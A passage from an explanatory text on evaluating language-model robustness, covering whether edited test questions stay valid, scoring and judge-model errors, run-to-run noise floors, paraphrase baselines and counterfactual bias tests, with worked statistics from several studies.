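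TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentiment fell from 95.4% to 9.0% when only the examples that passed the checks were counted. The automatic filters account for much of that drop. Typos passed the checks more often than word swaps, probably because readers can work out the intended word.

Real failures remained after the checks. ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, averaged 93.2% on the original tasks and 41.7% on the benchmark. The benchmark score is close to a worst case, because most of the automatically edited items were chosen because they had fooled three other models.

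Invalid edits are also likely to be more common among apparent failures than among edits in general. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their judgment stayed the same for 85% of ordinary test sentences, but for only 71% of the sentences that a search had selected because the swap changed the model's prediction. An accurate model changes its answer when an edit changes the task, so a search for changed answers tends to collect invalid edits. Checking a random sample of all edits can therefore underestimate how many apparent failures come from invalid edits.

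### Reversed words and familiar function names

Newer models raise the same question in programming. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models edited versions of 50 problems from LeetCode, a site where people practise programming. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each problem went through up to ten cumulative edits of one kind:

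- deleting a tenth of the remaining words
- replacing an ordinary term with obscure jargon
- reversing or changing a key word, for example from "max" to "min"

The models produced 11,853 programs, which the researchers ran on each problem's original tests.

When the function's descriptive name stayed in the prompt, about 85% of the programs still passed after heavy deletion. The models already failed 8 to 15% of the unedited problems, so deletion lowered the pass rate very little. When a neutral name replaced the descriptive one, the median pass rate after heavy deletion fell to 65%. A name such as "countSegments" can be enough to identify a well-known problem, and the drop is good evidence that the models relied on such names.

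The amount of text removed is less clear. The abstract gives the figure as 90%, but deleting a tenth of the remaining words ten times would leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original words.

It is also unclear whether passing was a mistake. Ismailov and Asanova call the 85% "over-robustness" in the abstract, but later describe the same pattern as "genuine robustness". The models had to return code, so they could not ask about the missing words. Guessing the familiar problem from its name may have been the most useful response available. Whether the function name is a spurious feature here depends on what a good programmer should do with an incomplete request, which was not decided before the test.

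When the key word changed but the function name stayed the same, only 54% of the programs failed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova treat this as the share that changed in response to the edit. But a program that fails the original tests does not necessarily solve the new problem. It may contain a bug or solve neither problem, and 8 to 15% of programs failed before any edit.

Passing the original tests does not prove that a model ignored the edit either. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to edit each question so that a correct answer to the new version would fail the original tests, but they had no new tests to confirm this. They acknowledge that some of the new questions may have been compatible with the original tests.

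One of the problems edited to include jargon asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. The edits replaced "characters" with "glyphs", "phonemes" and other terms, and all six models still split the string at the spaces. The paper counts this as a failure to adapt, but a careful programmer might well do the same, because spaces still separate the segments whatever the characters are called.

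A reversed problem that keeps its old function name can also contradict itself. The text may describe a minimum while the name still refers to a maximum, and it is not obvious which the model should follow. Replacing the name with a neutral one removes the conflict. Doing so lowered the median pass rate on the original tests from 46% to 34%, which suggests that the old name had led to some of the answers that solved the original problem. Some of the drop may be ordinary failure, since the neutral name also lowered pass rates when the edit only deleted words.

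Ismailov and Asanova recommend grading models on the edited task in future. Running both sets of tests would separate most of these possibilities.

| | Passes the new tests | Fails the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the original tests** | The tests do not distinguish the two tasks | The program solves the old task |
| **Fails the original tests** | The program solves the new task | The program solves neither task |

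### A procedure for checking edits

For most language tasks, people's answers take the place of the new tests. A tester can collect them as follows.

1. Mix original and edited questions, and give each reader only one version of any item. Readers who see both versions may judge how small the edit looks instead of answering the question.
2. Hide the model's outputs and the expected answers.
3. Let readers choose "ambiguous" or "cannot be answered" as well as an ordinary answer. Without these options they have to guess, and a lucky guess will make a broken question look sound.
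4. Collect at least two independent answers to each version, and a third where the first two differ.
5. Include some edits that are known to change the answer, to check that readers notice them.
6. Mark a pair as valid if readers give the same clear answer to both versions, as changed if they give different clear answers, and as ambiguous otherwise. Keep the verdict for every pair, not just the totals.

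Answers to the original questions show how often people disagree when there is no edit. In the digit study, all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unedited images, so disagreement about an edited image was probably due to the edit. In many language tasks, people agree less often about the unedited examples.

When a question is too hard for any readers the evaluator can afford to hire, experts can instead compare both versions and judge whether the reference answer still follows from the edited one. The experts need carefully worded instructions. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

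The tester should also report how often readers agreed, with a correction for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts each approve 90% of the edits and agree about 91% of them. If they had approved edits at random at that rate, they would have agreed 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A related measure for larger groups was 0.11 for the edited question-and-answer items in *Adversarial GLUE* before the human checks, so the readers agreed little more than chance would predict.

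### What a judge model can miss

Human checks are slow, and many testers now ask a language model to approve the edits. Romanou and colleagues used both methods for Brittlebench. They checked the four kinds of edit most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. For each combination of edit and benchmark, three experts examined 35 pairs of original and edited questions, and GPT-5 judged 100, or 2,400 pairs in all. GPT-5 found only five pairs in which the edit had changed or removed crucial information, through changes such as a split in the phrase "greater than" or the loss of a word like "of" between two quantities. Romanou and colleagues conclude that 99.8% of the edits were sound.

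The experts agreed with one another 89.2% of the time. When they disagreed about whether an edit did damage, at least one of them must have thought it did. They therefore apparently raised problems with about a tenth of the pairs or more, whereas GPT-5 raised problems with 0.2% of its larger sample.

GPT-5 also agreed with the experts 94.0% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when most edits are sound. If people reject 6 edits out of 100, a judge that approves everything will agree with them 94% of the time and catch none of the bad edits. The share of human-rejected edits that the judge also rejects is a more useful measure, and planting known bad edits is an easy way to estimate it. In a separate check, Romanou and colleagues planted poor paraphrases to make sure that their human raters used the whole scale.

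A judge model may also share the weakness under test. A model that tends to overlook "fewer" when solving a problem may overlook it again when comparing two versions. The original and edited questions in Brittlebench had an average similarity of 0.962 out of 1, but a similarity score reflects the whole text, and a single reversed word may hardly change it.

An edit approved for one task has to be checked again for another. When prompts for programming problems contained split words, models copied the splits into their code, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which cannot run. A reader would repair split words in an ordinary question, but for a program the tester first has to decide whether the model should repair a broken name or reproduce it exactly.

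### Correcting the count

Suppose a test has 200 pairs of questions, and readers find that the edit changed the correct answer in 20 of them. The model's answer changed on 36 pairs. The flip rate is 36/200, or 18%, but that figure mixes brittleness with correct responses to questions whose correct answer had changed.

Only 180 pairs are valid. If the totals are all that is known, there are two extreme possibilities:

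- The model changed its answer on all 20 invalid pairs. That leaves 16 brittle flips among the valid pairs, or 16/180 = 8.9%.
- The model changed its answer on none of the invalid pairs. All 36 flips are then brittle, and the rate is 36/180 = 20%.

The true rate lies somewhere between 8.9% and 20%. It can be higher than the uncorrected 18%, because invalid pairs on which the model kept its answer add to the denominator without adding any flips. In general, for N pairs with I invalid edits and F changed answers:

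lowest rate = max(0, F − I) / (N − I)

highest rate = min(F, N − I) / (N − I)

Subtracting the 20 invalid pairs from the 36 flips and reporting 8.9% would assume that the model changed its answer on all 20, which is the most favourable case for it. Narrowing the range requires matching each verdict on an edit with the model's answers to that pair. If the model changed its answer on 14 of the 20 invalid pairs, there are 22 flips among the valid pairs, or 12.2%. The 14 removed flips are not automatically successes, since the new answers may be wrong. On the other 6 invalid pairs the model kept its old answer, which is excess invariance if that answer was right before the edit.

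The range is wider if readers check only a sample. Suppose they examine 50 of the 200 pairs and find that the edit changed the task in 5, which is again 10%. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 22%, or about 7 to 44 invalid pairs in the whole test. With 44 invalid pairs, the brittle rate could be anywhere from 0% to 23%.

If the budget covers only some of the pairs, it makes sense to start with the 36 on which the answer changed, because checking them shows how many flips are brittle. Readers should see these mixed with pairs on which the answer stayed the same, so they cannot tell which ones the model supposedly failed. The unchanged pairs still need checking eventually, since they affect the denominator and excess invariance can only occur among them.

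Ambiguous pairs should be counted separately. If 10 of the 180 pairs are ambiguous and 4 of the 22 flips occurred on them, the flip rate is 12.2% (22/180) with those pairs included and 10.6% (18/170) without them. Reporting both rates shows how much the result depends on the ambiguous pairs.

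## Ruling out the scoring method and chance

Even when an edit doesn't change the correct answer, a recorded flip may be due to scorer error or chance. A tester can check for both without making new edits, by rereading the saved outputs to find scoring errors and rerunning the unedited questions to measure how often answers flip by chance.

### How scorers read an answer

Log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that a model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token after a multiple-choice question. It takes the most probable letter as the answer, regardless of what the model writes. This suited early language models, which could continue a text but followed instructions poorly. But a chat model may start its reply with something other than a letter.

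Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, compared the letter with the highest first-token probability with the answer that the model went on to write. The two differed on 10.2% of questions for Mistral-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-7B. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, Gemma scored 30.2% by its first token and 50.8% by its written answers. When the researchers shuffled the options, Gemma's written answers changed less than its first-token choices, though they still changed. Mistral's written answers were no steadier than its first-token choices. *My Answer is C* (2024) notes that a model may refuse to answer questions on sensitive topics, but first-token scoring still records whichever of the four letters has the highest probability.

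Answer matching does use the written reply. A program looks for a pattern such as "Final answer: 11" and compares what it finds with a reference answer. It can fail to find the answer, or find it but not recognise that "2.00" and "2$" are the same amount. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for 36 models on 15 tasks. It treated a large judge model's verdicts as correct. On a sample, that model agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time.

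On free-form mathematics, scoring by matching understated Llama-3-70B's accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of which were lost because the program could not find an answer in the expected place. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3-27B followed the format almost perfectly but still lost 28.7 points, mostly because its wordy answers did not match the reference. Qwen3-32B dropped about 18 places in the multiple-choice ranking.

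A scoring error looks like brittleness when it affects one version of a question more than another. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly both before and after an edit. The scorer misses 5% of the right answers to the original questions but 20% of those to the edited ones, because the new wording leads to longer replies. Measured accuracy then falls from 76% to 64%. If another program has to read the output, ignoring the required format is a real fault, but the tester should count it separately from a wrong answer.

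A judge model receives the question, the response and usually a reference answer, and decides whether the response is correct. It handles paraphrase better but makes its own errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges with one may reject a correct answer that the reference leaves out. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. In most of the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, so measured accuracy was 62.1% by the judge and 72.0% by the raters.

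The choice of judge matters too. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Qwen-3 models to mark answers to ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the 14-billion-parameter version marked correctly 99.1% of the time and the 0.6-billion version only 50.2%. A judge can also hide brittleness. If it accepts both 11 and 24 as answers to the marble problem, a model that switches between them will look perfectly stable.

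### Replacing the older scorers with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates varied the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the requested form of reply, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". The researchers compared older scoring methods with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the older method was log-likelihood, which they could apply only to the four open models. For two other benchmarks, it was answer matching.

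For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across the templates was 28 percentage points with log-likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B, from about 14 points to 2.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

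ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0.8 if two neighbours among four models swap places. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation for the four open models rose from about 0.30 to 0.92. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50 for the same models. With all seven models included, the GPQA-Diamond average was 0.90, perhaps because models that differ more in ability are easier to rank consistently.

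A judge model was not always necessary. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the matching program used algebra software to test whether two expressions were equal. Its scores gave rankings as steady as the judge's, at 0.96 for both.

A lenient judge could also have produced these steady scores, so its verdicts need checking against human ones. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (kappa of 0.92 overall). Correctness was identical across all 12 templates for 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that the templates had little effect, although on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions at least one template changed whether the answer was right.

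Requiring identical results on all 12 templates is a strict standard. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of departing from the model's usual result, about 31% of questions would show at least one departure. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes occasional departures from evenly divided results by measuring, for each question, the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong. With eleven right answers and one wrong one, 11 of the 66 pairs differ, or 17%. With six of each, 36 differ, or 55%.

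The older scorers therefore greatly exaggerated how much average accuracy changed on some benchmarks, and FormatSpread's reported spreads could include the same kind of error. Results on individual questions were still less stable than the averages.

To find such errors in a new test, the tester can run a second scorer on the saved outputs and read the answers on which the two disagree. People should also mark a sample of answers to the original and edited questions without knowing which version each answer belongs to. The tester should measure the scorer's error rate separately for each version, because a high overall agreement rate can hide a difference in error rates that creates false flips.

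### Variation without an edit

Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Even so, *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that temperature 0 is not strictly deterministic. Small numerical differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the provider groups requests, can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and one different token can change everything after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such effects were considerable for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0.

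Suppose a model answers every question correctly with probability 0.8. Two independent runs differ in correctness on a question if one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Among 500 questions, about 160 will switch between right and wrong across the two runs, even without an edit. Accuracy stays near 80% because about 80 questions switch in each direction.

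A metric's noise floor is how much it changes without any edit. For this model, the correctness-flip rate has a noise floor of 32%. A second model that always solves the same 400 questions and always fails the other 100 is also 80% accurate, but its noise floor is zero. Testers therefore can't infer the noise floor from accuracy alone and have to measure it with repeated runs.

A high floor also makes flips a poor measure of small effects. If an edit lowers the first model's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7 on every question, runs before and after the edit will differ on 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of questions. Two runs of the original version would differ on 32% and two runs of the edited version on 42%, so the average floor is 37%. The ten-point loss of accuracy raises the flip rate only one point above that floor. In general, if the chance of success is p before the edit and q after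 it, the flip rate exceeds the average floor by (p − q)². Single runs can detect complete reversals, but detecting smaller shifts requires estimating p and q from many runs.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise is a model's variation from run to run, and data noise comes from which questions were sampled. Comparing two conditions on the same questions reduces data noise, because a question that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the other.

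On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions and averaging over runs reduces this to 2 to 4 points. A test of an edit is already paired, so repeating the runs is often the easiest improvement. If the tester cares only about one fixed set of questions, prediction noise is the only noise that matters.

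Open-ended answers can vary much more. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 three questions about the same 1,000 customer-support records, such as what the main complaints were. If two runs list K₁ and K₂ themes and M of them match, the disagreement is 1 − 2M/(K₁ + K₂). The average was 0.765, which means only about one theme matched if each list had five. But a program matched the themes by how similar their names were, so it may have counted two names for the same complaint as a disagreement.

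A difference between prompts can persist across repeated runs without being brittleness. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from the same data under two similar prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they received the same prompt, but quite different lists for the two prompts. Chance cannot easily explain that difference, but the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been responding to a real difference in the instructions.

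### Changes that cancel out in the average

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) ran each question enough times to study questions individually. They placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters, before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, SimpleQA Verified and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. Pseudo-words carry almost no meaning, so they can hardly change the correct answer.

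Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each benchmark, mostly with reasoning switched off. The researchers ran each model on every question 20 times without the added text and twice with each of ten pseudo-word texts, at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers.

Let sᵢ₀ be the chance of a correct answer to question i without added text, and sᵢⱼ the chance with text j. With M texts, the average change on that question is

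Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

The average of Δᵢ over all N questions is the change in accuracy. Instability is the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction:

instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

For worst-tail degradation, the researchers sort the questions from the largest loss to the largest gain and average the losses in the worst tenth. If Δ₍₁₎ is the most negative change and m is a tenth of N, rounded up, then

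worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) (Δ₍₁₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎)

Suppose one of ten questions loses 60 points, another gains 60 and the rest do not change. The change in accuracy is zero, instability is 12 points and worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

Both measures are above zero even when the added text has no effect. If a model's chance of success on a question is 0.8 in both conditions, two estimates from 20 runs each will typically differ by about 10 percentage points. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative differences from cancelling, and choosing the worst tenth selects the questions whose results were worst by chance.

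Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor with a bootstrap, which creates artificial experiments by resampling real results:

1. For each question, take only the 20 results without added text.
2. Draw from them at random, with replacement, to make one fake set of results without text and ten fake sets with text.
3. Calculate instability and worst-tail degradation from the fake sets.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, average the results and subtract these averages from the real measurements.

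The table shows the results for five of the models on GPQA-Diamond, in percentage points. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability observed | Noise floor | Instability after correction | Worst-tail degradation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
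| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Across the four benchmarks, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points, while its instability reached 4.9. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points on average on GPQA-Diamond, but 53.2 points on the worst tenth of the questions. Chance accounts for about half of GPT-5.5's observed instability in the table and most of gpt-oss-120b's, so the uncorrected figures would have been misleading.

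Subtracting the floor is only a rough correction. It removes too much where the added text has a large real effect, because noise hardly increases the average size of the change there. As a second check, the researchers selected the worst tenth using half of the runs and measured their losses on the other half. This gave a higher figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the loss was 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral-Large-3, though with only 190 questions the 95% intervals were wide (6.9 to 24.4 and 40.0 to 74.8).

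Neither correction would remove a grading error that occurs more often when the added text is present. The bootstrap uses only answers given without the text, and splitting the runs leaves the same error in both halves.

The affected questions were largely different for each model. The researchers listed the tenth of questions most affected in each model, then measured the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of questions on both by the number on either. On MMLU-Pro, the overlap averaged 0.09, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. For two lists of 50 questions, that is about eight in common instead of five. The changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. Noise could weaken a correlation, but repeated measurements of the same model agreed well enough that a true correlation of 0.3 would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

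Removing a few bad questions from the benchmark therefore would not fix the problem. Answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Answers tended to change more on questions where GPT-5.4 was already uncertain, but its uncertainty did not predict whether the added text would help or hurt.

Even ten tokens of pseudo-words caused some instability, and longer texts generally caused more. Allowing GPT-5.4 a little reasoning sharply reduced the instability. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. Results without reasoning may therefore overstate the problem for systems that normally reason before answering, although performance on some questions still got much worse at higher reasoning settings.

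These results do not establish that pseudo-words are unusually disruptive. Testing that would require comparing them with other harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

### When to use each measure

Average accuracy is the right measure when only the total number of errors matters. A company choosing between two prompts for sorting a million product descriptions wants the one that produces fewer errors, and if the errors are about equally serious, it matters little which descriptions are missorted. Average accuracy also works for comparing two models' overall ability on a benchmark.

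Single-question stability matters when someone depends on one answer. If irrelevant text in a patient's record changes their diagnosis, it doesn't help them that another patient's diagnosis becomes correct. The same applies when an automated system takes an irreversible action after one answer. Worst-tail degradation is useful in these cases because it measures the questions where performance drops most, while instability counts gains and losses alike.

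To test whether a model uses a surface feature, researchers also need results for individual questions. The feature can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, so the average change can be near zero even when the model uses the feature.

Like FLUKE's score, these measures need to be read alongside accuracy. On HLE, GPT-4.1's instability was only 1.0 point, but the model answered 3.8% of the questions correctly without the added text, so few correct answers could become wrong.

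## Comparing the tested edit with harmless edits

An edit that changes more answers than the noise floor has some effect, but that effect may come from the new wording rather than the attribute under test. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared a model's urgency ratings for the same emergency case with and without one added phrase about the patient's background, such as insurance or housing. Because random sampling was switched off, the study attributed every difference to the phrase. But the edited prompt also had an extra block of text, and a block about something harmless might have changed some of the same ratings.

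Swapping one attribute for another has the same problem. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of medical triage advice, uses a language model to swap the patient's sex. In one short case, this changes "male" and three pronouns. The instructions for the swap also cover nouns such as "mother" and "father". Taken literally, they would turn a man whose mother had breast cancer into a woman whose father had it, which changes the family history as well as the patient's sex.

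### One attribute, many wordings

Medical researchers know this problem as multiple versions of a treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for three months, others stop sooner, and some also use other milk. Starting breastfeeding therefore has no single effect on a baby's weight unless all these versions have the same effect. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, note that researchers usually assume there is only one version, often without saying so.

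Yang and colleagues apply this idea to prompts in *Compared to What?*. A prompt can convey an attribute such as a patient's sex only in words, and many wordings are possible. Every edit that changes the attribute therefore also changes the text, which makes it a compound treatment.

Different versions of the same edit can give opposite results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, salary and legal advice that should not depend on the user's race. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, an explicit statement or earlier conversations with a model. For a fourth cue, they compared prompts in African American English with the same prompts in standard English. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two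 cues gave opposite results for which group got higher salary figures or more "yes" answers, with non-overlapping 95% intervals. A researcher who used only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time.

Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each cue changed a model's answers compared with a prompt that had no cue. The changes had a correlation of about 0.98 between different races signalled by the same kind of cue, but only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race. So the models reacted more to the kind of cue than to the race it signalled. This does not rule out bias, because a correlation ignores constant gaps, such as a model suggesting $1,000 less to every Black user.

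One remedy is to repeat a test with several wordings of the attribute and see whether the effect persists. Yang and colleagues instead measured how much harmless edits change the answers and asked whether the tested edit changes them more.

### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

Their first test used 919 medical exam questions, after they had removed those where the patient's sex matters clinically. The harmless edit was a paraphrase, which they produced as follows:

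1. Swap the patient's sex and measure the share of tokens that changed.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 to reword part of the original, changing about the same share of tokens but not the meaning.
3. If the share is off by more than half a percentage point, report the error to GPT-5.2 and ask again, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt comes close enough, keep the nearest one that changes less text than the swap.

The paraphrase baseline is how much these paraphrases change the model's answers. The paraphrases have to change as much of the text as the tested edit does, because longer rewordings flip more answers. In a separate test on 100 medical cases, Yang and colleagues varied the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. A sex swap that changes 3% of the text would look harmless if compared with a paraphrase that changes 40%,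 and a long stylistic rewrite would look alarming if compared with a three-word paraphrase.

They also tried a simpler baseline, which adds the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." to every case. On one question, rewriting cases in colourful language caused more flips than adding this sentence, by 26 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 10 points for the 70B version. When compared with the paraphrases instead, the differences were 17 and 2 points. Much of the apparent effect of colourful language was therefore probably due to the amount of text changed.

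### Changes too small to flip an answer

An edit can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes", so the flip rate doesn't include the change. If the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer flips, although the shift is also ten percentage points.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures such shifts directly. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit, Q its probabilities after it, and M the average of the two. Then

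KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)]

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and k runs over the answers. JSD is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when no answer has a probability above 0 in both. In the example, JSD is 0.021 for the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.007 for the fall from 0.55 to 0.45, so it is smaller for the fall that changes the answer.

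Each question i then provides a pair of values, one for the tested edit and one for the paraphrase, and the test uses their difference:

Dᵢ = JSD(original, tested edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

A paired t-test divides the average of Dᵢ by its standard error. As in comparisons of accuracy, pairing removes much of the variation between questions.

Yang and colleagues gave the 919 exam questions to two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flipped 14.9% of its answers after the sex swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. Its average JSD was 0.101 for the swap and 0.096 for the paraphrase, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.285). The 70-billion-parameter model flipped about half as often, with rates of 7.4% for the swap and 6.0% for the paraphrase (p = 0.038). Its average JSD was 0.041 for the swap and 0.032 for the paraphrase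 (p = 0.016). The sex effect was still small in the larger model, but it was easier to detect than in the smaller one.

### Medical triage and pain relief

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains medical cases with the patient's sex swapped or removed, or with the text rewritten in uncertain or colourful language. A model decides whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests. The original study concluded that such edits affect language models more than they affect human experts.

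Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 100 cases with two Llama-3.1 models and added the paraphrase baseline. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change made 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after a correction for the number of tests, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model. The five measures describe the same outputs, so the 120 tests are not independent. An effect appeared in 2 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model.

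They also compared each edit with repeated runs of the unedited case. They drew ten answers before the edit and ten after it, then shuffled the twenty to see how often chance would produce as large a difference. For each edit, the table shows the number of questions, out of three, on which its effect was larger than each comparison.

| Edit | 8B: above repeated runs | 8B: above paraphrase | 70B: above repeated runs | 70B: above paraphrase |
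|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex swapped | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sex removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Colourful language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 14 combinations that exceeded chance variation, 2 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. A researcher who controlled only for chance would have reported six effects of uncertain language and two of the patient's sex. But the drop from 14 to 2 may overstate how much the paraphrases explain, because the two comparisons use different statistics and the paraphrase test is more demanding.

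The test found so little that it might have been unable to detect any effect, so Yang and colleagues ran two controls. The positive control swapped the patient's sex and asked whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, far above the paraphrase baseline. The negative control asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age. Nine of ten tests found no significant effect, and the tenth was only just significant (p = 0.046). The positive control shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but it gives little evidence that the method can detect moderate ones.

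Their reanalysis of Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain relief, is less convincing. An earlier study had found that GPT-2 Large, an old model, refused treatment at different rates by race, and refused Asian men most often. Yang and colleagues compared eight patient groups in pairs and found significant differences in 5 of the 28 pairs. In 4 of those 5, a matching paraphrase also had a significant effect, so they suggest that the apparent racial bias may largely be sensitivity to wording. But two effects can both be significant even if one is much larger or they go in opposite directions. Asian men were also at a disadvantage in 3 of the 5 differences, and random sensitivity to wording would not obviously disadvantage the same group repeatedly.

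A second analysis directly compared the effect of changing race with the effect of the paraphrase in GPT-2 Large and two Qwen3 models. It found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients, but the tests could detect only a disadvantage. GPT-2 Large favoured treating Black patients, with a p-value of 0.999, and a test in the opposite direction would have given a p-value of about 0.001. Since the swaps only changed White to another race, the paraphrase itself could have caused that difference.

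### Direction and size

Flip rates and JSD measure how much the output changes, but not in which direction. For bias, the direction can matter more. Yang and colleagues measured direction using 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, half of them about women. The model had to name each person's profession, and the outcome was the log-odds of "professor", ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of that answer.

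They swapped the gender in every biography and fitted a simple regression:

Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + error

Δᵢ is the log-odds for the swapped text minus the log-odds for the paraphrase. The direction dᵢ is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man. With this coding, β is the average of dᵢ × Δᵢ.

Here are two invented sets of four biographies:

| Swap | Δ in the first set | Δ in the second set |
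|---|---|---|
| to a woman | −0.7 | −8 |
| to a woman | −0.3 | +8 |
| to a man | +0.6 | +8 |
| to a man | +0.4 | −8 |
| **β** | **−0.5** | **0** |

The changes in the second set are much larger, but they have no consistent direction, so they cancel out. Swapping in both directions also removes any effect that all the edits share. If every swap lowered the log-odds by 1 just because it disturbed the text, the effect of the swaps to a man would cancel the effect of the swaps to a woman.

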